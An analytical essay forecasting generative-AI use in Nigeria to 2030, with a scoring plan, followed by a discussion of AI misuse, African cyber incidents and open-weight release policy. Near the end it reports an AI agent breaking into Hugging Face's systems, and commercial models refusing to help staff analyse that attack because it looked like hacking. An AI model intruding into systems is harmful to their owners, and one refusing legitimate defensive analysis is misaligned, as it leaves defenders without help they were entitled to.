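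## Building and scoring a forecast: Nigeria to 2030

Mobile phones spread quickly in Nigeria, but mobile money stalled there for years, so a forecaster has reason to consider both outcomes for AI. Nigeria's data are also as limited as those of most low-infrastructure countries. Microsoft put AI use in Nigeria at 8.7 percent in the first half of 2025, 9.3 percent in the second half and 10.1 percent in early 2026. Eleven other West African countries had exactly the same figures each time, so all three are regional averages.

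### A question someone can score

The forecast is for Microsoft's first published estimate of the percentage of Nigerians aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2030.

Naming the source avoids a dispute like the one over Kenya's two figures. The first quarter matches the season of the starting figure, which could matter because many users in poor countries are students, who probably use AI less in the holidays. Specifying the first estimate stops a later revision from reopening the question. The forecaster also has to decide in advance what happens if Microsoft changes something:

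| If this happens by 2030 | The question resolves to |
|---|---|
| Nigeria still shares a regional average | The shared figure |
| Microsoft estimates Nigeria separately | The separate figure |
| Microsoft changes its method or its list of 19 AI services | The figure from the new method |
| Microsoft publishes only half-yearly figures | The figure for the first half of 2030 |
| Microsoft stops publishing | Nothing, and the forecast goes unscored |

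The second row could change the answer by several points. Three neighbours with their own estimates were above Nigeria in early 2026: Senegal at 13.9 percent, Côte d'Ivoire at 13.1 and Gambia at 11.4.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) republishes Microsoft's figures, so they can be looked up there too. The World Bank's series on ChatGPT use would be a poor substitute. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) lists the series' source as a paid subscription service, and the file ends in May 2025.

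### Starting figures

The forecast starts from internet use, which was 39.2 percent in 2023. Adding two points a year, as before, gives 44 percent in early 2026 and 52 percent in early 2030. Misra and colleagues used the same 39.2 percent to convert Nigeria's 8.71 percent into 22.21 percent of people with internet access.

The calculation doesn't include electricity and smartphones as separate factors. Everyone who is online already has access to a device and a way to charge it, so multiplying by the shares of people with electricity or smartphones would count the same obstacle twice. Limited access to both still restricts how fast internet use can rise. About 60 percent of Nigerians had electricity in 2023, according to the World Bank, and 24 percent of Africans owned a smartphone in 2024.

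| Period | AI use | Internet use, projected | AI users as a share of internet users |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 8.7% | 42.25% | 20.59% |
| Second half of 2025 | 9.3% | 43.25% | 21.50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 10.1% | 44.00% | 22.95% |

The extra decimals only make the arithmetic easier to follow. The mismatch in age groups probably makes the last column somewhat too high, but most of the error cancels when the forecaster multiplies by internet use again at the end.

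News reports on Microsoft's update for the second quarter of 2026 give an average of 16.2 percent for the Global South but no figure for Nigeria. If Nigeria kept pace with the Global South, it was at about 10.6 percent.

### The central forecast

The ceiling is the number of internet users multiplied by the share of them who would eventually use AI. The central case sets that share at 60 percent, which means Nigerians who are online would eventually use AI about as widely as online Singaporeans did in 2025. That year, 61 percent of internet users in Singapore used AI, compared with 46 percent in Norway and 34 percent in Zambia.

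The logistic curve then takes four steps, using unrounded figures:

1. Convert the first and last shares into log odds, which rise in a straight line on a logistic curve. ln(20.59/(60 − 20.59)) is −0.649, and ln(22.95/(60 − 22.95)) is −0.479.
2. Divide the difference by the 0.875 years between the middles of the two periods. This gives a growth rate of 0.195 a year.
3. Extend the line by four years: −0.479 + 4 × 0.195 = 0.301. Converted back, this is 34.5 percent of internet users.
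4. Multiply by internet use in early 2030: 34.5 percent of 52 percent is 17.9 percent.

| Early in | Internet use | Ceiling on AI use | AI users as a share of internet users | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 44% | 26.4% | 23.0% | 10.1% |
| 2027 | 46% | 27.6% | 25.8% | 11.9% |
| 2028 | 48% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 13.8% |
| 2029 | 50% | 30.0% | 31.6% | 15.8% |
| 2030 | 52% | 31.2% | 34.5% | 17.9% |

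Simpler methods give similar answers. Adding 1.6 points a year, Nigeria's recent pace, gives 16.5 percent. Nigeria's rate was 37 percent of the North's in early 2026. If that ratio holds and the North keeps gaining 5.2 points a year, Nigeria reaches 17.8 percent. Constant percentage growth gives 20 percent. All four methods rest on the same three figures, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent methods would.

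### Changing one factor at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others at their central values.

| Factor | Slow case | AI use in 2030 | Fast case | AI use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of phones and data | Internet use gains 1 point a year | 16.5% | Internet use gains 4 points a year | 20.7% |
| Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo | People newly online use AI at half the usual rate | 16.5% | Better models raise the number of users by 21% | 21.7% |
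| Access to American chatbots | Two years of uptake lost | 14.9% | No restriction, as in the central case | 17.9% |
| Growth rate | 0.13, from the first two figures | 16.0% | 0.28, from the last two figures | 20.3% |
| Share of internet users at the ceiling | 40% | 16.6% | 80% | 18.4% |

Language makes the largest difference, about five points between the slow and fast cases. The 21 percent gain equals the estimated penalty for countries where a low-resource language dominates, and it is close to South Korea's extra growth over the United States. At the top of that estimate's confidence interval, the gain would be 38 percent and AI use would reach 24.7 percent, compared with 18.6 percent at the bottom. The fast case also requires models to become fluent in three languages soon enough for people to notice well before 2030.

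Cheap data would raise internet use more than AI use. If it doubled the growth of internet use, the share of Nigerians online would rise by an extra eight points, but only about a third of these newcomers would be using AI by 2030, a gain of 2.8 points. If newcomers took up AI at half the usual rate, the gain would be 1.4 points. This slower uptake is plausible while handset prices are rising. allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Opportunity Hinges On Power, Broadband, Skills* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in July that weak infrastructure, limited digital access and skills shortages could hold back AI's benefits in Nigeria.

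Restrictions can only lower the forecast, and how much depends on what people lose. If American companies or the US government withheld only the newest models, Nigerians would keep using older ones and Microsoft's figure would not change. The slow case assumes that Nigeria loses every American chatbot and that uptake does not grow for two years while people move to Chinese services. About two years passed between the launch of ChatGPT and the breakthrough of China's DeepSeek.

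The ceiling matters least in the 2030 forecast, although it caused a lot of trouble in the backtests. Nigeria's growth is slow enough that its curve would still be well below most ceilings in 2030. Extending the same curves to early 2036 gives 24 percent with the low ceiling and 35 percent with the high one.

This ranking depends on how far the forecaster moves each factor. A four-year freeze in uptake, for example, would cut AI use to 11.9 percent and make access the most important factor. AI use would be about 12 percent if the slow cases in the first four rows all happened together, and about 28 percent if the fast ones did.

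### Widening the range

A range of 12 to 28 percent covers only the errors the forecaster thought of. The phone backtests give a better idea of the errors the forecaster didn't think of. Ten curves fitted to Kenyan and Nigerian subscriptions produced five-year forecasts that typically missed by a factor of 1.6. Errors in a growth rate build up over time, so a four-year forecast should miss by a little less, a factor of about 1.5. If such errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of outcomes would fall between 11 and 29 percent.

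Eight of those ten curves were too low, but this doesn't justify raising the forecast, because the Kenyan curve for mobile money was far too high for Nigeria.

The calculation also includes a one in ten chance of a stall, in which AI use ends up between roughly 8 and 12 percent.

A break in the series is more likely. The phone figures for Nigeria and Ethiopia had three breaks in about 40 country-years, which implies a 27 percent chance of a break in any four years. A 40 percent chance seems fairer for Microsoft's series, because Nigeria may get its own estimate and Microsoft says it is still refining the measure. The two largest breaks in the phone data cut the figures by about a quarter, so the calculation lets a break move the result by that much in either direction.

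Weighting these possibilities by probability gives a median of 17 percent, with a 50 percent interval of 12 to 23 percent and an 80 percent interval of 9.5 to 30 percent.

| AI use in early 2030 is above | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 15% | 60% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 30% | 10% |

The range is wide, but the forecast gives only about a 2 percent chance that AI will spread as fast as mobile subscriptions did, which would take it to about 43 percent. A ministry planning a service for 2030 should therefore assume that most working-age Nigerians will not be using a chatbot on their own.

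### How published forecasts compare

There are few numerical forecasts of AI adoption in individual poor countries. Microsoft's reports estimate current use but don't forecast future use, and other organisations tend to forecast things that adoption depends on, such as smartphones. But some published claims imply a figure for Nigeria.

If internet access were the only obstacle, as Misra and colleagues suggest for poorly connected countries, AI use would rise only to about 12 percent by 2030. That estimate is probably too low, since the share of internet users who use AI has risen in each period so far.

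The forecast that smartphone adoption in sub-Saharan Africa will rise from 54 percent in 2024 to 81 percent in 2030 implies a higher figure for Nigeria. If Nigerian internet use grew at the same rate, it would reach about 58 percent, and AI use would be 19.9 percent. Rising phone prices make that growth less likely.

Microsoft expects growth from better language support but doesn't say how much or when. The fast language case above, 21.7 percent, is one way to quantify it.

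In 2025 Misra and colleagues saw adoption levelling off at 25 to 40 percent in richer countries and suggested that this might be a ceiling under current conditions. Five countries were above 40 percent in the first half of 2025, and ten were by early 2026. IT之家 reports that Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50 percent in the second quarter. A forecaster who used 40 percent as a ceiling would have been wrong within a year, much like those who fitted curves to early Kenyan phone subscriptions.

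### When a laptop in Lagos can run today's frontier

A security ministry or a university may care more about when an ordinary laptop, working offline, can run a model as good as the best public models of December 2026. That date depends on model developers and hardware rather than on how many Nigerians use AI.

The forecast starts from the estimated 10 to 16 months before frontier performance reaches a gaming card that can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters. A laptop has less room. If the operating system, other programs and the conversation take half its memory, a laptop with 16 gigabytes has 8 left, enough for about 15 billion parameters at 4 bits. The rest of the wait depends on how quickly smaller models catch up with larger ones:

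months = *G* + *H* × log₂(40/*P*)

*G* is the wait for the gaming card, *P* is the number of parameters (in billions) that fit on the laptop, and *H* is how many months it takes to halve the size of the model needed for a given ability. The table assumes *H* is between 4 and 12 months, with 8 as the central value. This is a guess and the weakest number in the forecast.

| Laptop memory | Parameters that fit | Central date | Range |
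|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 7 billion | August 2029 | August 2028 to September 2030 |
| 16 GB | 15 billion | December 2028 | April 2028 to September 2029 |
| 32 GB | 30 billion | April 2028 | December 2027 to September 2028 |

The real range should extend later. The gaming-card estimate dates from August 2025, and since then the best open-weight models have grown to trillions of parameters. Developers might also stop publishing weights, in which case the date might never come. A reasonable forecast for the 16-gigabyte laptop is a 45 percent chance by the end of 2028 and perhaps a 10 percent chance that it takes until after 2031.

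Even then, the laptop would be slow, because the processor has to read the model's weights from memory to write each token. At 60 gigabytes a second, a plausible speed for an ordinary laptop, an 8-gigabyte model writes about 7.5 tokens a second. A short answer would take 40 seconds, and one that needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 45 minutes. Long agent tasks would need more memory than the laptop has, so a match on question-and-answer tests would come well before a match on hour-long work.

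The two forecasts respond to different events:

| Change | AI use in Nigeria, 2030 | Date for the 16 GB laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Internet use gains 4 points a year instead of 2 | Up 2.8 points | No change |
| Chatbots become fluent in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo | Up 3.8 points | No change |
| Developers stop publishing strong open-weight models | Hardly any change | Possibly never |
| High memory prices leave most people with 8 GB laptops | Slightly lower, if phones also cost more | 8 months later |

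The laptop forecast can be scored only if the forecaster specifies the test as well as the machine. In one version, the forecaster predicts whether, by 31 December 2028, an open-weight model running offline on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and no separate graphics card will score at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best public model of 5 December 2026. Epoch AI would have to test the compressed model that fits on the laptop, not the full-size original. A private test would be even better.

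### Scoring the forecast

A single result in 2030 is little evidence of the forecaster's skill. If AI use is 28 percent, the 80 percent range contains it, but so would a range of 0 to 100 percent.

Interval coverage is the share of ranges that contain the outcome. Over many forecasts, about 80 percent of the 80 percent ranges should contain it. The forecaster could use the same method for 20 countries that have their own estimates and expect about 16 hits. If the ranges were the right width and the errors were independent, 12 hits or fewer would happen only about 3 percent of the time. But the errors are related. For example, a decision by OpenAI to end free chat would affect every country at once. The twelve West African countries that share a single estimate count as one test.

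Coverage alone rewards wide ranges, so forecasters also use an interval score, where lower is better. For an 80 percent range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If the outcome is 18 percent, the range of 9.5 to 30 scores 20.5, while a narrower range of 16 to 20 scores 4. If the outcome is 23 percent, the wide range still scores 20.5, but the narrow one scores 34.

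The Brier score serves the same purpose for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The table shows the average score across three questions (whether AI use will exceed 15, 20 and 25 percent) for the forecast and two simple alternatives.

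| Outcome in 2030 | This forecast (60%, 36%, 19%) | Certain of 16.5%, the straight line | Certain of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 17% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 22% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Each rival forecast scores best if it happens to be right and does badly otherwise. The forecaster should publish such comparisons with the score, because 0.11 is a good result on a hard question but a poor one where extrapolating a straight line gives a perfect forecast.

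The central curve gives 11.9 percent for early 2027, with an 80 percent range of 10.5 to 13.4 percent if the series has no break. Microsoft published its figures for the first quarter of 2026 in May, so the first score could come in the spring of 2027.

### When to update, and signs of failure

The forecaster should rerun the calculation whenever Microsoft publishes new figures or the ITU revises its internet data, and keep a dated copy of every input. Nayyar and colleagues do this for the World Bank's report, noting, for example, that they used the internet figures downloaded on 11 June 2026. Without dated copies, nobody can tell later whether a forecast changed because conditions changed or because past data were revised.

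A new figure should move the forecast only partway toward the value it implies. If AI use in early 2027 is 13 percent instead of the forecast 11.9, fitting the same curve from the first half of 2025 to that figure raises the forecast for 2030 from 17.9 to 21.1 percent. A difference of about one point in 2027 therefore changes the 2030 forecast by about three. Some of that difference may be noise in a regional average, so it would be prudent to move the forecast halfway, to 19.5 percent, until another figure confirms the change.

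One flat reading should raise the probability of a stall, but it doesn't establish one. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft's estimates fell slightly for Jamaica and Ukraine, and both rose in the next period. China gained only 0.1 points in early 2026, after gaining 0.9 in the previous period. A figure of 10.3 percent for Nigeria in early 2027 would be about five times as likely in a stall as under normal growth, so it would raise the probability of a stall from 10 to about 37 percent.

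If two readings in a row fall outside the one-year range on the same side, that is a stronger warning that the growth rate is wrong. The forecaster should also watch Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire and Gambia. If all three diverge from the regional average for a year or more, that average may be a poor guide to Nigeria, and a separate estimate for Nigeria could make its figure jump.

The hardest error to notice is a correct forecast of total AI use that rests on wrong predictions of internet use and uptake. AI use could reach 13.8 percent in early 2028, as predicted, while internet use was still at 44 percent. In that case 31 percent of internet users would already be using AI, instead of the predicted 29, and the limit that internet use places on AI use would have stopped rising. Total AI use would stay close to the forecast for another year or two before growth slowed, so the forecaster should score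 the predictions for internet use and uptake separately each year.

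## From adoption to proliferation risk

The central forecast for Nigeria is that 17.9 percent of working-age people will be using AI in early 2030. That helps a ministry plan a farm advice line, but it is almost no use to a security ministry trying to predict when somebody could use AI to shut down a power company. Proliferation depends mostly on what a few unusual people can do, while the adoption rate measures how many working-age people use AI at all.

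### Harms that need many users and harms that need one

Some harms grow with the number of users. If one AI user in a thousand uses AI to commit fraud, a country with ten times as many users has about ten times as many fraudsters using AI.

Other harms need only one capable person or group. Suppose that a share *p* of users both can and would cause a given harm, and that a country has *N* users. The chance that at least one such person is among them is

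*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Each user is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so all *N* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The probability that at least one is harmful is therefore *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The table uses a *p* of one in a million for the rare harm and an assumed working-age population of about 120 million for Nigeria.

| AI users | Chance that at least one can and would cause the rare harm | Fraudsters, at one user in a thousand |
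|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1,000 |
| 12 million (Nigeria, early 2026) | Over 99.99% | 12,000 |
| 21 million (Nigeria, 2030 forecast) | Over 99.99% | 21,000 |

Growth in adoption greatly affects the rare harm between the first two rows but has no effect on it between the last two. The number of fraudsters, however, nearly doubles by 2030.

Nobody has measured *p*, and *P* is very sensitive to it. With a million users, *P* is 1 percent if *p* is one in 100 million and over 99.99 percent if *p* is one in 100,000.

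The formula also treats users as a random sample of the population, which is probably its worst fault. In a country with ten million adults, ten might be both able and willing to cause the harm. If 1 percent of adults use AI and those ten are no more likely to use it than anyone else, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one of them does. But skilled people who want a tool tend to get it early. If each of the ten has a 50 percent chance of already using AI, the chance that at least one does is 99.9 percent, even though the country's adoption rate is still 1 percent.

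For a harm that attackers can cause from abroad, such as hacking, *N* is the number of AI users worldwide, which is over a billion.

### Who can turn access into capability

An attack does not necessarily follow when someone who could cause harm starts using AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain which states and armed groups take up new ways of fighting. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which summarises Horowitz's book of that name, an adopter needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, so few navies have them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a militant group must reorganise itself to adopt it.

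The theory is hard to test because organisational capacity is hard to observe. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to measure it, reasoning that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing on H-Diplo, an online forum for scholars of international history, argue that a group's size is a better measure. Forecasters therefore have no agreed indicator of which groups will use AI well.

For AI, the financial barrier is already low. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports AISI's estimates of the cost of running models through a long simulated cyberattack. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with a leading closed model from several months earlier and just over $1 with the cheapest open-weight model tested. Those prices exclude the skilled people, access to a real target and time that an actual operation needs, so organisation is probably the larger obstacle.

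A country's absorptive capacity may be low on average while one criminal group inside it has plenty. Defence, however, requires every bank, hospital and power company, including the weakest, to absorb new practices. Low average capacity therefore holds back a country's defenders more than its most capable attackers.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how AI capabilities spread to more actors in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given standard, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let a fixed budget buy a better model, which they call the performance effect. The biggest companies therefore reach a dangerous capability first, followed by smaller firms and then individuals. By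 then the biggest companies have even more capable models.

The fall from $1,000 to $5 is about 3.8-fold a year. At that pace, a $100 million training run would cost $10,000 after seven years. A group that can download a model doesn't need to wait for training costs to fall, and Pilz and colleagues treat published weights as a separate, irreversible route to proliferation. Its delay is the capability lag of perhaps four to ten months, plus the time it takes to find a machine or a hosting company that can run the model.

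The leaders' advantage can help defenders, since a company with a stronger model may find a software flaw before attackers can exploit it with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues say this can fail if progress reaches a ceiling, which lets followers catch up, or if a field favours the attacker. Biology is their main worry, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

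### Capable actors in poorly connected countries

North Korea shows how little the average citizen's access can matter. Its government lets hardly anyone use the global internet, yet South Korean officials estimate that its cyber forces have several thousand members, fewer than one North Korean in 2,000. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The state selects and trains these people over years, and many work from countries with better connections. An adoption curve for North Korea would not have shown this capability. The case also supports Horowitz, because few poor governments have built an organisation like that.

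Armed drones spread in a different way. Ethiopia's government used foreign-made drones in the war in Tigray, which began in 2020, when the country had fewer than one mobile subscription for every two people. Both sides in Sudan's civil war use them too. Foreign suppliers sold finished aircraft and could provide training, so these forces did not need to design anything. Ready-made products reduce how much organisation an adopter needs, and an AI agent that plans and carries out its own steps might do the same. The comparison is limited because, as Commey points out, drones need factories, spare parts and operators, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights.

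AI misuse has already reached poorly connected countries. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic listed malicious uses of Claude, including cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. The cases in that report involved Kenya, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Mali, and those responsible included state propaganda bodies, their proxies and criminals. These are only the cases Anthropic found on its own service, so they can't show how common misuse is.

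### Fraud after mobile money

The widest evidence on crime comes from INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026). Of the 36 African countries that answered its survey about 2025, 97 percent reported mobile money fraud. In Kenya, where mobile money spread furthest, criminals took over about 123,000 phone numbers and drained an estimated $3.8 million from the attached wallets. The average loss of about $31 per number is serious for a poor household.

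This kind of harm grows mainly with the adoption of mobile money, not AI. A fraudster with a chatbot needs victims who have mobile wallets, even if those victims have never used AI. East Africa has more active mobile money accounts than any other region of the continent, and INTERPOL describes it as a hub of mobile money fraud.

New users may also be easier to defraud. In a study of South Africa, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) warned that bringing poorer customers into a weakly protected financial system can spread cyber risk. It later argued (2023) that rural, low-income and first-time users are the least able to recover from a loss and may abandon digital services altogether. Adoption could therefore lead to fraud that slows further adoption.

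Fraud does not necessarily rise in step with the number of users. Tanzania reported 19 percent fewer fraud attempts after it enforced stricter SIM card registration. Forecasting fraud therefore requires estimating both how many people will have accounts and how well companies and regulators will protect them.

Some of INTERPOL's most quoted figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. But in 2025 police broke up one fraud network in Zambia that had cost 60,000 victims $300 million. If the 2025 totals include that network, it accounts for the whole increase in both figures.

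INTERPOL also states that 55 percent of cybercrime cases involved AI, and allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) repeats the figure. It is the sum of the 47 percent of survey respondents who answered "occasionally" and the 8 percent who answered "frequently". It therefore measures how many respondents see AI in crime at least occasionally, and the share of cases involving AI could be far lower.

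### Victims before they are users

A country can suffer from AI-assisted attacks before many of its people use AI. INTERPOL already considered African countries "particularly vulnerable" to cybercrime in 2021, when 38 percent of Africans were online, because of weak networks and security. Recent incidents fit that description:

- A suspected ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, hit Uganda's electricity transmission company in August 2025. Fewer than 8 percent of working-age Ugandans used AI in early 2026.
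- Ransomware stopped Nigeria's customs service from clearing cargo the same month, at a cost of about $18 million in storage fees.
- A basic security mistake at Namibia's national telecoms provider exposed about 500,000 records.
- Intruders broke into Somalia's electronic visa system.

INTERPOL does not attribute any of these four attacks to AI. The attacks exploited weaknesses that already existed, so an attacker with better tools would have plenty of targets. A failure at a national power company would also harm people who have never owned a phone.

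Weak police forces add to the problem. In INTERPOL's survey, 94 percent of agencies did not have enough tools to examine digital evidence, and only 17 percent of countries had a cybercrime unit with more than 100 staff.

Poor connections offer some protection, since attackers go where the money and the computers are. South Africa, one of the continent's heaviest AI users, accounted for 92 percent of the ransomware that the security company TrendAI detected in Africa. The share partly reflects where TrendAI has customers, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A country's risk may therefore be highest midway through adoption, when its banks, customs and power grid are online but it has not yet learned to protect them.

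The same model can thus be tolerable in one country and dangerous in another. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), whether a released model crosses the threshold of unacceptable risk depends partly on how much harm the receiving society can withstand and recover from. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests ways to measure this capacity, such as how quickly organisations install security updates, how many cybersecurity professionals a country has, and how large its stocks of medical supplies are. A security ministry would learn more from tracking these measures than from tracking the share of people who use chatbots.

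### What the phone and mobile money records can contribute

Adoption records for mobile phones and mobile money are still useful for forecasting harms that grow with the number of people connected. They give a range for how many Nigerians will have a phone, a mobile wallet or a chatbot by 2030, and so for how many a fraudster could reach. They also show that adoption in a country can stall for years, in which case the number of people a fraudster could reach stops growing too.

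The two adoption records are almost useless for forecasting harms that a single capable group could cause. Neither includes an event like the release of an open-weight model, which can give every skilled group in the world the same new ability in one day. A phone also didn't give a user in Lagos in 2003 the ability to damage a power grid alone.

| Harm | What mainly drives it | What the forecaster should predict |
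|---|---|---|
| Fraud against individuals | Number of people with phones and wallets, and how well companies protect them | Mobile money use and losses per account |
| Influence campaigns | Number of people on social media, and who pays for the campaign | Social media use and the dates of elections |
| Attack on a utility or bank | One skilled group, at home or abroad | When a capable model becomes freely available, and how fast defenders fix their systems |
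| Biological attack | One group with laboratory skills and materials | The same release date, plus controls on materials |

Only the Nigerian forecast's estimate of when a laptop could run today's frontier models is relevant to the last two rows. Even that date is probably too late as a warning, because a criminal group could rent a larger machine or pay a hosting company to run the model long before then.

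### The adaptation buffer

Dangerous capabilities normally appear first in a few companies' models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides such preparation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. The table uses the same three categories to sort measures suggested by Toner and by Pilz and colleagues.

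| Aim | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Cloud companies check who rents large amounts of computing power | Suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend | Operators of power and water systems update their security, and developers build the best AI into common defensive software | Health services monitor for new diseases and stockpile protective equipment |
| Remedy | Governments plan how the economy would recover | Manufacturers prepare to produce vaccines quickly |

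Many of these measures need no AI, which suits a country with little access to it. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, or researchers can predict the capability sooner so that preparation starts earlier. Earlier warnings cost a poor country nothing if the researchers publish them.

The buffer starts and ends at about the same time everywhere, but defenders start work at different times. TechCentral reports that only about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview at first, while South Africa's large banks were still working out what the model meant for their defences. FinDev Gateway (2026) notes that most of the organisations with early access were big American technology companies and financial institutions. It found no clear sign that the resulting protection would reach mobile money operators or small lenders in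 developing countries.

Those operators could still benefit indirectly. If a large company uses the model to find and fix a flaw in software that runs worldwide, a Ugandan utility also gets the fix, provided it installs the update. Protection often fails at that step. INTERPOL's report counts more than 6,000 exploitable weaknesses across Africa in 2025 and describes them as well documented and publicly known.

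### Does restricting access buy time?

Supporters of lasting nonproliferation argue that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people, so governments should track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models and require safeguards. Toner agrees about the danger but thinks the policy would fail. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb still takes a lot of enriched uranium, but the cost of a given AI capability keeps falling. A government would therefore have to watch more and more people for less and less effect. Toner still supports short delays because they lengthen the buffer.

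Commey asks which groups a restriction on an AI model delays. A state or a well-funded criminal group may steal the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital can do none of these. Commey assigns each group an average waiting time for a substitute. With the paper's illustrative values of about 13 months for sophisticated attackers and 17 months for defenders, 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute after a year. Publishing the AI model immediately would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. The best argument for restriction is that publishing would also help nearly all the casual misusers, who have no other route.

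Some policies give selected defenders the model first and the public later. Commey calculates the chance that such a defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

chance = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *τ* is the length of the head start in years, *μ* is 1 divided by the average number of years the defender needs, and *λ* is the same for the attackers. The table assumes that attackers need seven months on average, the middle of the range for the capability lag.

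| Defender's average time to protect itself | Six-month head start | One-year head start | Two-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (a large bank) | 66% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 year | 27% | 34% | 37% |
| 2 years (a poorly funded utility) | 15% | 20% | 22% |

The times are guesses, but the pattern holds for a wide range of them. Extending the head start from one year to two raises the slow utility's chance by 2 percentage points, while halving the time it needs raises it by 14. A restriction that slowed attackers would help more than a longer head start alone. If attackers needed 14 months instead of seven, the utility's chance with a two-year head start would rise from 22 to 34 percent. All these figures assume that the utility gets early access, since it has no head start of its own if it must wait for the public release.

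Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Commey recounts that commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack because the material looked like hacking. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. A single incident can't show how often this happens, but an African bank with no such fallback would have been unable to finish the analysis.

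Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards did best in 44 percent of them, giving defenders a head start in 31 percent, and permanent restriction in 18 percent. Publishing with few safeguards did best in the rest. These shares are not probabilities, and the share for permanent restriction ranged from 8 to 32 percent depending on how widely Commey varied the assumptions. The best policy depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as how fast real defenders act.

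For a low-infrastructure country, the evidence favours short restrictions over permanent ones. Short restrictions would delay foreign attackers, probably by a few months, and local attackers with few resources for longer. But the delay would do little to protect Uganda's electricity company unless someone also sends it tested fixes and pays engineers to install them.
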